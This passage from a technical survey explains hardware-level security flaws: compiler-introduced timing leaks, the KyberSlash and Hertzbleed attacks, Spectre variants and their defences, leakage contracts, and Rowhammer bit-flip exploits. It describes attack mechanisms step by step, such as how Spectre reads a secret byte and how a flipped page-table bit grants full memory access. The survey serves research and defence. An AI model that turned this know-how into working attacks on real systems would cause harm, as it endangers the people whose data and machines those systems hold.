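Suppose a program must return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. An ordinary "if" breaks the first rule. A constant-time version turns the secret bit into a mask, which is all 1s or all 0s, and computes

(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

If x is 1100 and y is 1010, the mask 1111 gives 1100 OR 0000, which is x. The mask 0000 gives 0000 OR 1010, which is y. The program performs the same operations with either mask.

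Programmers usually apply these rules to source code, but the compiler and processor can perform different operations as long as the result is correct.

### Compilers that put the branch back

The mask works only if the compiler keeps it. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) found in *Breaking Bad* that compilers often recognise the mask as a choice between two values. In LLVM, a popular set of compiler tools, one clean-up step replaces the arithmetic with a general "select x or y" instruction. A later step translates this into code that suits the processor. On some processors that code is a branch, which the programmer was trying to avoid. On others it calculates the address of x or y from the secret and loads the value from there, which breaks the second rule.

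To measure how often this happens, Schneider and colleagues built eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of LLVM and GCC, another common compiler, with up to seven optimisation settings. They ran each program with different keys and compared the instructions and memory addresses it used. After removing leaks that were already in the source code, they had these results for 5,716 compiled programs:

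| Leak introduced by the compiler | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one branch that depends on a secret | 429 | 7.5% |
| At least one memory address that depends on a secret | 368 | 6.4% |

Five of the eight libraries had such leaks, including HACL*, whose developers had formally proved that its source code had none. The libraries had more leaks on less common processors, and newer compilers seemed to introduce more than older ones, probably because they optimise more aggressively. Turning optimisation off reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them.

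These percentages don't give the chance that a library on someone's laptop is vulnerable, because the sample gives a lot of weight to unusual processors and settings. Some of the leaks may also be too small to exploit. But the test could also have missed leaks, because it examined only the runs it recorded and ignored instructions whose duration varies.

Results are better on small examples. *DALC-CT* (2026) presents a tool for checking compiled code and reports consistent verdicts on 22 well-known examples across two compilers and three optimisation settings. That is weak evidence about whole libraries, because Schneider and colleagues found that even harmless-looking changes, such as moving the mask into its own function, could bring leaks back.

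Programmers had wrongly assumed that a compiler would preserve the form of the arithmetic as well as its result. Two of the five affected libraries had fixes by the time the study came out. Some compilers provably preserve constant-time behaviour, but Schneider and colleagues say that these compilers support fewer processors and produce slower code, so few projects use them. Programmers can also write the critical parts directly in machine instructions, but must repeat the work for each type of processor.

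A less demanding option is to check the compiled program. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes a set of tools for producing constant-time programs, which compare the best and worst possible running times and test whether measured times are linked to secrets. Checkers also make mistakes. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) compares two of them, BINSEC/REL2 and TIMECOP, on new digital-signature methods. In one case, the code set the last bit of a secret number to 1 and then tested whether the number was zero. It never could be, so the test leaked nothing, but TIMECOP raised an alarm because it only tracks where secret data goes.

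### KyberSlash: division by 3329

Kyber is an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST has adopted it under the name ML-KEM. Its official code was supposed to be constant-time, but one line doubled a secret number, added 1664 and divided the result by 3329. According to *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025), this seemed safe because compilers usually turn division by a fixed number into a multiplication, which is faster, and a programmer who checked the compiled code would probably have seen just that. But GCC generally keeps the division when it is told to make a program small instead of fast, which is a common setting for small devices.

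On a Raspberry Pi 2, a single-board computer, the division takes about 20 clock cycles longer when the number being divided is 3329 or more. An attacker can exploit this by sending specially chosen messages for decryption. In the version of Kyber that Bernstein and colleagues attacked on the Pi, the secret key consists of 512 whole numbers from −3 to 3. One of their messages makes a particular t equal to 208 − 72s, where s is one number from the key.

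- If s is 3, t is −8. Kyber's arithmetic wraps around at 3329, so this becomes 3321. Doubling it and adding 1664 gives 8306, and the division is slow.
- If s is anything else, t is between 64 and 424. The number to be divided is at most 2512, and the division is fast.

Other messages test for other values of s and other parts of the key. The attack recovered the whole key in all ten trials, each of which took about two to four hours.

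A similar division elsewhere in the code was easier to exploit. On a small Arm processor, where the timing differences were only a few cycles, the attack took about four minutes when the target timed itself and 20 minutes when a second device timed it.

Kyber's developers replaced both divisions with explicit multiplications in December 2023, and at least a dozen other libraries were changed too. Some of the researchers had found the first flaw while trying to prove a version of Kyber correct. Their tool labels each number as secret or public and forbids dividing secret ones. It missed the second flaw at first because they had labelled encrypted messages as public, which is normally right. But Kyber re-encrypts each message during decryption as a check, and the result has to stay secret.

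Bernstein and colleagues also extended TIMECOP to detect divisions that use secret data. When they ran it on a large collection of encryption software, it flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations. They did not check how many were exploitable.

Multiplication can also leak secrets through timing. The *KyberSlash* website warns that some processors multiply certain numbers faster than others, and that this behavior is often undocumented. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, points out that future processors could add such shortcuts without violating the instruction set's specification. Code that is constant-time today could then leak on a new chip, which is the problem leakage contracts are meant to solve.

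### Hertzbleed: clock speeds that depend on data

A program that always takes the same number of clock cycles can still vary in how many seconds it takes. Modern processors adjust their clock speed to control how much power they use, and that power depends partly on the data, since changing more bits inside the chip generally takes more energy. MIT CSAIL's *Hertzbleed*, the summary of a talk by Yingchen Wang and Riccardo Paccagnella, explains that on Intel and AMD processors this can make the clock speed depend on the data. Attackers had long been able to read secrets from a chip's power use, but they needed a way to measure it. The Hertzbleed attack, which the researchers published in 2022, lets them read secrets remotely by timing the computation instead.

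The researchers used it to extract keys from constant-time versions of SIKE, another encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. Their website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, reports that they confirmed the effect on several generations of Intel and AMD processors, and that Intel considers all its processors affected.

Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their versions of SIKE to block the attack. The changes made the software 5% and 11% slower, respectively, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022). Other researchers have since broken SIKE by different means. Turning off Turbo Boost, which lets Intel processors run faster than their normal speed, is not a reliable fix. Intel told BleepingComputer (*New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*) that the leak can occur with or without it, and referred developers to its guidance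 on writing cryptographic software.

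## Spectre: processors that leave traces of work they undid

Constant-time programming applies to the instructions a program runs. Processors also run instructions that the program never reaches, and then cancel the results. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, recovers secrets from the traces this cancelled work leaves in a cache. Paul Kocher, who had published the first timing attacks on encryption two decades earlier, helped discover it.

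### Caches and speculative execution

A processor can read data from a cache in a few cycles but may need hundreds to get it from main memory. The cache holds data in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. When a program reads a byte that is not in the cache, the processor copies in the whole line that contains it, usually pushing out an older line to make room. The instruction set specifies what value a read returns, which is the same whether it comes from the cache or main memory. It leaves out how the cache works and how long the read takes.

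Someone who can time a read can therefore tell whether the line was already in the cache, and so whether another program has used it recently. With 32-byte lines, as Reineke notes, the timing doesn't reveal the lowest 5 bits of the address, because they only give the position within the line.

Slow memory is also one reason processors predict branches. Suppose a program has to compare two numbers to decide which instructions to run next, and one of the numbers is in main memory. Waiting for it would waste hundreds of cycles. Instead, a circuit called a branch predictor uses a record of earlier branches to pick the more likely path, and the processor starts running the instructions on that path, which is called speculative execution. The processor keeps the results if the prediction was right, and otherwise discards them and takes the other path. Most predictions are right, so this saves a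 lot of time.

### How Spectre reads a secret byte

The simplest version of the attack, variant 1, needs a piece of code like this in the program under attack:

```
if input < size of A:
    y = A[input]
    z = B[64 × y]
```

The first line is a bounds check, which a program with a buffer overflow lacks. Suppose A has 16 one-byte elements at addresses 1000 to 1015, and address 1040 holds a secret byte with the value 83. An input of 40 would point to the secret, but the check blocks it. The attack goes as follows.

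1. The attacker runs the code many times with inputs from 0 to 15. The check succeeds every time, so the predictor comes to expect success.
2. The attacker pushes the size of A and all of B out of the cache, for example by reading a lot of other data.
3. The attacker submits 40. The processor has to fetch the size of A from main memory, and in the meantime it follows the prediction and runs the two lines below the check.
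4. A[40] is the byte at address 1040, so y is temporarily 83.
5. The processor reads B[64 × 83], which is B[5312], and copies that line into the cache.
6. The size of A arrives. Since 40 is not less than 16, the processor discards y and z and skips both lines, as the program requires.
7. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 lines of B. Only line 83 is fast, so the secret is 83.

Multiplying by 64 gives each possible value of the byte its own cache line. An attacker who can't access B can fill the cache with their own data beforehand and check afterwards which of that data the processor pushed out.

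The wait in step 3 gives the processor time to do both reads. Gerlach and colleagues found that the XuanTie C910, a commercial processor, ran about 7 instructions past a bounds check when the size was available immediately, and about 61 when the size was delayed (figures listed in *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

Every result the instruction set specifies is correct throughout. The program rejects the input 40, memory doesn't change, and y and z never receive a value that later instructions can use. The map α from the start of this report keeps registers and memory and drops the cache, so the detailed step and the simplified step agree exactly.

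The program's author has also done nothing wrong by the usual standards. According to the instruction set, nothing the program does depends on the byte at address 1040. Switching to a memory-safe language wouldn't help by itself, because these languages prevent overflows by adding bounds checks, and a bounds check is the branch that the processor mispredicts.

### Meltdown and Spectre variant 2

Meltdown, disclosed at the same time as Spectre, also reads secrets from cache traces, but it doesn't need a mispredicted branch or any code in the victim. The attacker's own program reads an address that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to all memory. The processor raises an error, but on affected chips the next few instructions could use the forbidden value before the error took effect, and one of them could leave a trace of it in the cache.

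Meltdown came from a particular design choice, so chip makers could remove it from new processors. To protect existing ones, operating system developers took most of the kernel's memory out of the address map that ordinary programs use. Spectre is harder to remove because it exploits prediction itself, which processors need for their speed.

Spectre variant 2 uses indirect branches, which jump to an address held in a register or in memory. The predictor must also supply the destination of these branches. An attacker trains it so that the kernel speculatively jumps to existing kernel code that reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache, much like the two lines below the bounds check. Researchers call such code a disclosure gadget. The attack resembles return-oriented programming, except that the kernel never jumps to the gadget in the execution that the instruction set describes.

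### Why patches did not end it

Programmers can block variant 1 by following the check with an instruction that halts speculation, or by masking the index so that it stays inside the array even on a wrongly predicted path, but they have to find every place that needs this. For variant 2, most defences wipe the predictor or keep the kernel's predictions separate from those of ordinary programs. *TONTOU*, a 2026 MIT paper by Trujillo and Yan, traces how successive attacks defeated these variant 2 defences.

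| Defence | Assumption that failed | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline: turn indirect jumps into returns, with a safe prediction already in place | The processor predicts returns only from its list of recent calls | Retbleed |
| jmp2ret: send all returns on AMD chips through one central return and clean its prediction on entry to the kernel | Nobody can plant a prediction after entry | Inception |
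| Enhanced IBRS: keep user and kernel predictions apart | User programs can't influence which kernel prediction the processor picks | Branch History Injection |
| Clear the record of recent branches on entry to the kernel | The kernel's own branches can't create harmful predictions | Training Solo |

In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi found another gap in the separation of user and kernel predictions. The predictor takes some time to register the outcome of a branch and whether the kernel or an ordinary program was running. On Intel processors, an attacker could exploit this delay to train the kernel's predictions from an ordinary program.

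*SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence, attributes such failures to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions. These attacks still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel, even though its developers have worked on Spectre for years. Several attacks from 2026 each showed a different assumption to be false.

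#### Interrupt Injection

Trujillo and Yan noticed that all the cleaning defences depend on an attacker being unable to interfere after the processor cleans a prediction and before it uses it. On AMD chips this gap can be tiny. A defence called saferet makes a call just before each return in the kernel, which puts a harmless address at the top of the processor's list of predicted returns. Only two instructions, occupying 6 bytes, separate the call from the end of the return.

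An ordinary program can still trigger activity in the gap by setting a timer. When the timer expires, the processor pauses the kernel and runs a routine called an interrupt handler. Security engineers had considered interrupts harmless because the handler is part of the kernel. But an attacker can prepare the predictor so that, while the handler runs, the processor wrongly treats ordinary instructions as calls and adds an address of the attacker's choice to its list. When the handler finishes, the kernel's return speculatively jumps to that address.

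Trujillo and Yan made the gap easier to hit by pushing saferet's instructions out of the cache, so that the processor had to wait for them. With the system call they chose, about 2% of interrupts landed in the right place while the registers held values they controlled. That was enough to attack an AMD Zen 2 machine with Linux's latest defences and read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. Linux randomises the kernel's location in memory, so they first had to find it, which took a median of about nine minutes and succeeded in all ten attempts. In five of ten further runs, averaging 18 minutes, they also located the file that holds the scrambled root password.

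The evidence on other chips is weaker. Trujillo and Yan produced mispredictions on Intel processors, but they did so in a test module they had added to the kernel, and they did not build a complete attack for Intel. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that one of Intel's built-in protections worked on one generation of chips but failed on another, even though it has the same name on both.

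AMD released a patch. Intel paid a reward but told the researchers that no new defence was needed, because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". In its announcement *TONTOU* (2026), Intel says that its existing guidance covers the attack and that it has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan object that this guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences don't stop the technique. Arm called the attack "passive leakage", which the company does not actively protect against.

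Intel's position is reasonable as an estimate of today's risk, since a complete attack would also require a suitable gadget at a place the kernel already jumps to. But Trujillo and Yan cite earlier research that found such gadgets in Linux, so this obstacle may not last. Cleaning the predictor again when the interrupt ends looks like a workable fix on AMD. On Intel it could help the attacker, because the attack works as long as the interrupt leaves the record of recent branches in the same state each time, and wiping the record would do that. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should help.

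#### Branch Target Reuse

Web browsers translate JavaScript into machine code while a page runs and delete that code when they no longer need it. New code may then occupy the same addresses. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the VUSec research group has developed an attack that exploits this, called Branch Target Reuse, which also applies to similar compilers in language runtimes and the operating system kernel.

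The attack exploits the false assumption that deleting code also deletes the data the processor gathered from running it. According to *Nowy atak na procesory Intela, AMD i Arm*, a summary on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, the predictor keeps the old jump destinations, so the processor can enter the new code at the wrong point. The summary also reports that every processor tested was vulnerable and that an attacker could extract a password hash in a few minutes.

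#### SKYFALL and confidential virtual machines

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one server, under a program called a hypervisor. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that even the company running the hypervisor can't read it. Its threat model therefore includes an attacker with full control of the hypervisor, who is much more powerful than an ordinary program.

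*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, exploits a shortcut in AMD's caches. The processor predicts which of several places in the cache holds a line by using a short fingerprint of the address, called a micro-tag. Two addresses can have the same micro-tag, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data before it checks the full address. Earlier attacks used collisions between virtual addresses, the ones that programs use. The researchers found that some privileged operations and internal memory use micro-tags made from physical addresses, which identify the actual location in memory. An attacker can choose a virtual address with the same micro-tag as one of these.

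AMD's existing defences relied on the processor cleaning up after it had handled protected data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains how researchers avoided the cleanup. When the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor loads part of the virtual machine's saved state into the cache before the failure and leaves it there. The researchers used this to recover saved register values and a disk-encryption key. They had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in its registers, but they say a real attacker could instead run the machine step by step until the key appeared. They also recovered decrypted microcode, the chip's internal instructions, which AMD distributes in encrypted form.

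AMD lists corrected microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November. Customers have to get the update from their server's maker. Even customers of a large cloud may have to do part of the work themselves. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google tells customers with virtual machines on AMD's Turin processors to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart the machines to protect against three other side-channel flaws.

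#### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for many customers on shared servers. Giving each program its own process, with separate memory enforced by the operating system, would take too much time and memory, so programs from different customers share a process. Cloudflare's defence, DyPrIs, looks for programs that behave like a Spectre attack and moves each one into its own process.

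This works only if the monitoring detects an attack before any useful data leaks. The Hacker News quotes researchers who demonstrated that "the production implementation of DyPrIs was insufficient".

#### RISC-V

RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company can use for its own chips. In January 2018, the RISC-V Foundation stated that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre or Meltdown. The statement did not cover later chips that speculate more. According to Lyu and colleagues, Gerlach and colleagues have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on three commercial RISC-V processors, the XuanTie C910 and C920 and the SiFive P550.

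A defence that works on one of these chips may not work on another. RISC-V has instructions called fences, which make a program's memory operations take effect in a certain order. Gerlach and colleagues found that a fence between two writes did not suppress the cache trace of a failed read on the C910, but Lyu and colleagues found that the same instruction weakened such traces on the P550. Both chips comply with the instruction set, which specifies the order of memory operations but not what traces speculation may leave. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that developers have to test Spectre defences on each processor until RISC-V has an instruction specified to stop speculation.

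### Leakage contracts

Patches address attacks that researchers have already found. A leakage contract instead specifies for programmers what each instruction may reveal, and the chip must reveal nothing more. Reineke builds such contracts from small units called atoms.

Let σ be a state of the processor as the instruction set describes it, with the contents of its registers and memory. An atom is a pair (π, φ). The test π decides whether the atom applies in σ, for example because the next instruction is a division. The function φ gives the information that the instruction may then reveal, such as the number it divides by. A contract is a set S of atoms, and in state σ it reveals

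LC_S(σ) = { φ(σ) : (π, φ) is in S and π(σ) is true }.

A running program passes through states σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The contract trace is the list LC_S(σ₀), LC_S(σ₁), LC_S(σ₂) and so on. The attacker trace is what an attacker can observe on the real chip in each clock cycle, for example whether an instruction has just finished.

A contract is sound for a chip if it covers everything the attacker can learn. Take any two starting states that have the same caches and predictors but may differ in their registers and memory. Soundness requires that

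same contract trace ⇒ same attacker trace.

In Reineke's example, a simple processor takes 32 cycles to perform a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The table compares three possible contracts for the division instruction.

| | 84 ÷ 1 | 84 ÷ 42 | 84 ÷ 7 | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration in cycles | 1 | 32 | 32 | |
| Contract reveals the number being divided | 84 | 84 | 84 | No |
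| Contract reveals the divisor | 1 | 42 | 7 | Yes |
| Contract reveals whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The contract that reveals only the number being divided is unsound because 84 ÷ 1 and 84 ÷ 42 have the same contract trace but different durations. Revealing the whole divisor is sound but reveals more than the chip leaks, since an attacker can't tell 42 from 7. Revealing only whether the divisor is 0 or 1 is enough. If programmers have to assume that the whole divisor leaks, they must never divide by a secret number, but under the more exact contract they can safely do so if the secret number is always at least 2.

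A program is secure under a contract if changing its secrets never changes its contract trace. If the contract is also sound for the chip, changing them never changes the attacker trace either, so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. Programmers can therefore check their code against the contract without studying the processor, and chip designers can check the processor without knowing which programs it will run.

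The guarantee fails if the contract is wrong for the chip. Kyber's original code divided a secret number by 3329. Under a contract in which division reveals only the divisor, this is secure, because 3329 is public. But on a Raspberry Pi 2, the time division takes depends on the number being divided, so the contract is unsound there.

Spectre exposed the same fault in the usual rules for constant-time code. Written as a contract, those rules define a trace of what a program reveals: the path it takes, the addresses it reads and writes, and the inputs of instructions with variable timing. When the program from the Spectre example receives the input 40, the instruction set specifies that it skips both reads. Its trace is the same whether the secret byte is 83 or 84, but the processor speculatively performs the reads and loads a different line of B for each value. The contract is therefore unsound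 for any processor that speculates in this way. Researchers have repaired the contract by making it follow mispredicted paths too, which adds the address of the second read to the trace. The program then fails the check, so its author knows to change it.

Chip makers have taken a step in this direction. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they work on, and RISC-V has extensions with a similar guarantee. Reineke warns that these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and that nobody has yet worked out how to express the guarantees precisely as leakage contracts.

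### What researchers have proved about real designs

Proving soundness means examining every state a processor could be in, so researchers started with small open designs. Reineke lists proofs for three simple RISC-V processors (DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex) and for one simple design that runs instructions out of order. The tool LeaSyn can also construct a contract for such a design and prove it sound, although people still have to suggest suitable atoms.

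*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves more about a single processor, covering both its results and its timing. The design predicts branches and handles interrupts, input and output. Interrupts make the proof difficult because an instruction set lets the processor choose, within limits, when to respond to one. A chip could leak a secret bit by responding immediately if the bit is 1 and later if it is 0. An ordinary correctness proof would accept this chip, which makes it an example of the refinement paradox in hardware.

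Lau and colleagues rule it out by requiring the processor's visible behaviour to be a function of public information alone. If a program's contract trace doesn't depend on its secrets, there must be a function f such that, for every possible secret,

what the attacker has seen after m cycles = f(m, public information).

The proof leaves f open, so designers can still choose when the chip responds to interrupts, as long as no secret affects the choice. It also rules out timing channels nobody has discovered yet, which no patch can do. Lau and colleagues combined it with a proof about an encryption program, Salsa20, to prove in a single theorem that the program doesn't leak its secrets through timing on this processor. The contract isn't part of the theorem's statement, so a mistake in the contract couldn't make the theorem false.

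The processor is far from a commercial one. It supports a small selection of RISC-V instructions, runs one thread at a time and can't modify its own program. The proof covers timing measured in whole clock cycles and excludes power consumption, so it doesn't cover attacks such as Hertzbleed, in which the number of cycles stays the same but the length of each cycle changes.

This approach is hard to apply to commercial processors, mainly because their designs are secret, so outside researchers can't prove theorems about them. Intel and AMD also publish the specification of their instruction set as prose and informal pseudocode. Academics have written formal versions, but neither company has adopted one. Publishing the designs probably wouldn't be enough, since Reineke thinks they are too complex for even the companies' own engineers to verify with current methods. Designing a processor around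 its contract from the start may be more promising.

### Searching closed chips for leaks

Researchers can still test a closed chip against a contract. A tool generates a program and two inputs that give the same contract trace, runs the program on the chip with each input, and compares the traces left in the cache. A difference proves that the contract is unsound for that chip, but finding none is only weak evidence that the contract is sound, because the tool can try only a tiny fraction of all programs.

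This method has found real vulnerabilities. Reineke reports that the tool Scam-V found one in Arm's Cortex-A53. Revizor, which tests contracts that include speculation, rediscovered Spectre and several other known attacks without any information about the processor's internals. Later versions found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, and Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method and found three vulnerabilities in how processors handle errors. TREVEX, presented in 2026, also works without information about the processor's internals, but it searches for data that turns up where it shouldn't during speculative execution.

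Lyu and colleagues built ProcReverser, a system that uses AI agents to work out how a chip behaves. Researchers need to know this before they can judge whether an attack or a defence will work on the chip. One agent designs an experiment, another reviews it, and others write the test program, repair it and interpret the measurements. They gave the agents 26 questions, such as how many return addresses the predictor can store. On the C910, they could check 16 of the answers against published information, and the agents were right in 65 of 80 attempts (81%). A single agent doing all the jobs, without the system's evidence checks, was right only 17.5% of the time.

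The checks make the agents state in advance which measurements would distinguish the possible answers. In one test on a simulated processor, the agents had to find out whether the chip prefetches data, or loads it before a program requests it. Reading memory in order was faster than reading it in random order, and without the checks the agents wrongly took this as proof of prefetching. With the checks, the system detected that a planned measurement was missing, had the agents make it, and reached the right answer.

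On the SiFive P550, whose design is not public, the agents reached conclusions, some only partial, on 23 of the 26 questions. They found that the predictor stores 16 return addresses, that the chip prefetches data, and that what the predictor learns from one program persists when another runs on the same core. None of the software methods they tried returned the predictor to its untrained state, so a defence that depends on clearing it would need another method on this chip.

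## Rowhammer: changing memory by reading its neighbours

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data that belongs to someone else, not just read it as Spectre does. The attacking program does nothing but read its own memory very fast. Rowhammer is a form of software-based fault injection, the last of Piessens's four kinds of layer-below attack.

### How a memory cell loses its value

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip when needed. The cells sit in rows, often of 8 kilobytes, and many rows form a bank. To read even one byte, the chip has to open the whole row. It raises the voltage on a wire that runs along the row, which releases the charges into a store called the row buffer. This drains the cells, so the row buffer immediately writes the charges back.

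Charge also leaks out of the cells on its own, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly by opening it and restoring the charge. In DDR3, the usual type of memory in the early 2010s, this happens at least once every 64 milliseconds.

Each time a row opens and closes, the changing voltage on its wire disturbs the rows beside it, and some of their cells leak slightly faster. Opening a row once makes no noticeable difference, but if a program opens it hundreds of thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the chip reads a 1 as a 0, or a 0 as a 1 in cells that use an empty capacitor for 1. The next refresh makes the mistake permanent by writing the wrong value back at full strength.

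Software treats a cell as 0 or 1, so the map α gives the same value to a full capacitor and a half-empty one. In the simplified model, reading one row never changes another. This holds while the neighbouring cells are nearly full, but fails once they have lost almost enough charge to change value. Spectre leaked secrets through details that α drops, but left every documented result correct. With Rowhammer, the equation for a correct abstraction fails because the real memory ends up with a different value from the one the model predicts.

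### The first measurements

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 129 DDR3 modules from three large manufacturers. The tests caused errors in 110 of them (85%), including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Most of the modules without errors were among the oldest. Manufacturers had been making cells smaller and packing them closer together, which leaves less charge in each cell and makes it easier to disturb.

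The most sensitive of the three modules examined closely had its first error after a row was opened 139,000 times. At one opening every 55 nanoseconds, this takes less than 8 milliseconds, an eighth of the time between refreshes. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

A program can do this without special privileges, but it has to get past two shortcuts. Repeated reads of one address normally come from the processor's cache and never reach the memory chip, so the program must clear that data from the cache each time. The row buffer also keeps the last row open, so the program has to alternate between two rows in the same bank to make each one close and reopen. On an Intel Haswell computer, such a loop flipped about 22,900 bits in a 2-gigabyte module across two tests, while a loop that read only one address flipped none.

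Manufacturers had known about disturbance between cells since the first commercial DRAM chip and tested for it before selling their products. Testing for cells that leak on their own would not have helped much. Kim and colleagues left three modules without a refresh for ten seconds and found about a million leaky cells in each, but hammering could flip only 700, 220 and 19 of these, respectively.

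### From a flipped bit to control of a computer

Kim and colleagues suspected that an attacker could use these errors to take over a computer. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed how to do this in a post on Google's Project Zero blog. Dullien later wrote the formal account of weird machines.

Their main attack changes a page table. For each program, the operating system keeps a table that lists where the program's pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, are in physical memory. The processor uses this table to look up every address. A program can't write to its own table, which keeps it out of memory that belongs to the kernel or other programs.

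Suppose a program's page 5 is in physical page 12, and physical page 14 holds part of the program's own page table. In binary, 12 and 14 differ by one bit.

| | Table entry for page 5 | What the program changes by writing to page 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 1100 (physical page 12) | Its own data |
| After the flip | 1110 (physical page 14) | Its own page table |

After the flip, the program can write any physical page number into the table. The processor still follows the table as its manual describes, so the program can read and change all of the computer's memory.

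A random flip would rarely land in such a convenient place, but the attacker can improve the odds. Flips tend to recur in the same cells. In Kim and colleagues' tests, more than 70% of the vulnerable cells failed in all ten rounds. The attacker can hammer their own memory first, find a cell that flips at a useful position, and return the page containing it to the operating system, which will probably reuse that page for a page table. The attacker also makes the operating system create enough page tables to fill most of the memory, so that a corrupted entry is likely to point to one of them. Filling 3 gigabytes took about three seconds, and the attacker can repeat a failed attempt.

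A second attack escaped from Native Client, a system that let Chrome run machine code from websites after checking that every instruction was safe. The check was sound when it ran, but a later bit flip could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one. Seaborn and Dullien's program could exploit 13% of the possible flips. Google blocked the attack by forbidding programs in Native Client to use the instruction that clears data from the cache. Operating systems could not forbid that instruction in ordinary programs because the processor had no way to disable it.

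Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, though they warned that the sample was too small to be representative. Manufacturers already seemed to know about the effect, since a new memory standard included protections against it. Seaborn and Dullien thought manufacturers might have considered it only a reliability problem. A manufacturer may accept a rare crash, but an attacker can search for the conditions that cause flips and repeat them.

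### Faster refreshing and error correction

The simplest defence is to refresh the memory more often, so that an attacker has too little time to flip a bit between refreshes. After a firmware update that had probably raised the refresh rate, one of Seaborn and Dullien's laptops took almost 40 minutes to show a flip instead of less than five. Kim and colleagues calculated that protecting their most sensitive modules would require a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds, and the memory would then spend 11% to 35% of its time refreshing.

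Server memory usually uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds check bits to the data. In the most common kind, any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four places.

- After one flip, only one valid combination is a single bit away, so the system restores it.
- After two flips, the nearest valid combinations are at least two bits away. The system can tell that something is wrong but not how to repair it.
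- After three flips, the result may be one bit away from a different valid combination. The system then "corrects" the data to the wrong value and reports nothing.

Engineers designed these codes for random faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays, which rarely hit the same small group of bits twice. Hammering can flip several bits in the same word. In one module, Kim and colleagues found over 180,000 64-bit words with two vulnerable cells, 2,248 with three and 18 with four.

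Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, carried out the first complete attack on servers with ECC and DDR4 memory, the generation after DDR3. The error-correcting code in the Intel servers they studied also tries to repair all the errors from a single faulty chip, and two flips were often enough to trigger a wrong repair. An uncorrectable error crashes these servers, so the researchers developed a way to look for usable flips without causing one. They produced flips within about 2.5 hours on servers with default settings, and changed an RSA public key in memory so that the server accepted signatures the key's owner had not made. Intel and the motherboard maker ASRock both considered the issue out of scope.

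### Tracking the rows that an attacker hammers

Since DDR4, memory chips have included a defence called target row refresh, or TRR. The chip detects rows that open unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It can track only a few rows at a time, so the defence works only if an attacker doesn't hammer too many at once. Researchers defeated it by adding decoy rows. The TRRespass attack hammered decoys and targets equally, and the later Blacksmith attack hammered the targets more often than the decoys.

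In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found the limit on an NVIDIA graphics card. Hammering up to 16 rows in a bank caused no bit flips, but hammering 17 or more consistently did, so they concluded that the tracker could hold 16 rows. Manufacturers keep the details of TRR secret, so researchers have to find such limits by experiment. The Hynix server memory that Kamadan and colleagues tested seemed able to track just one row per bank.

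Kim and colleagues had proposed a defence without a tracker, called PARA. It runs in the memory controller, the part of the processor that sends commands to the memory. Each time the controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability p. A particular neighbour therefore has a chance of p/2 each time, and the probability that it gets no refresh while the attacker opens the row N times is

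(1 − p/2)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this is about 2 × 10⁻²², which is negligible even if the attack continues for a year. But newer chips are more sensitive. GPUHammer reviews earlier measurements and reports a minimum of about 10,000 openings for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a type used in phones. With N = 10,000 and the same p, the probability is about 0.7%, and an attacker can try many times a second. Raising p to 0.01 would restore the original protection but require ten times as many extra refreshes. PARA also requires the controller to know which rows are neighbours.

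DDR5, the current generation, has better trackers. Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Phoenix* how these trackers operate and found a few gaps in their coverage, spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit the gaps, an attack has to stay in step with thousands of refreshes. Earlier methods fell out of step, but theirs detects when it has missed a refresh and adjusts. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested and gave the attacker full control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

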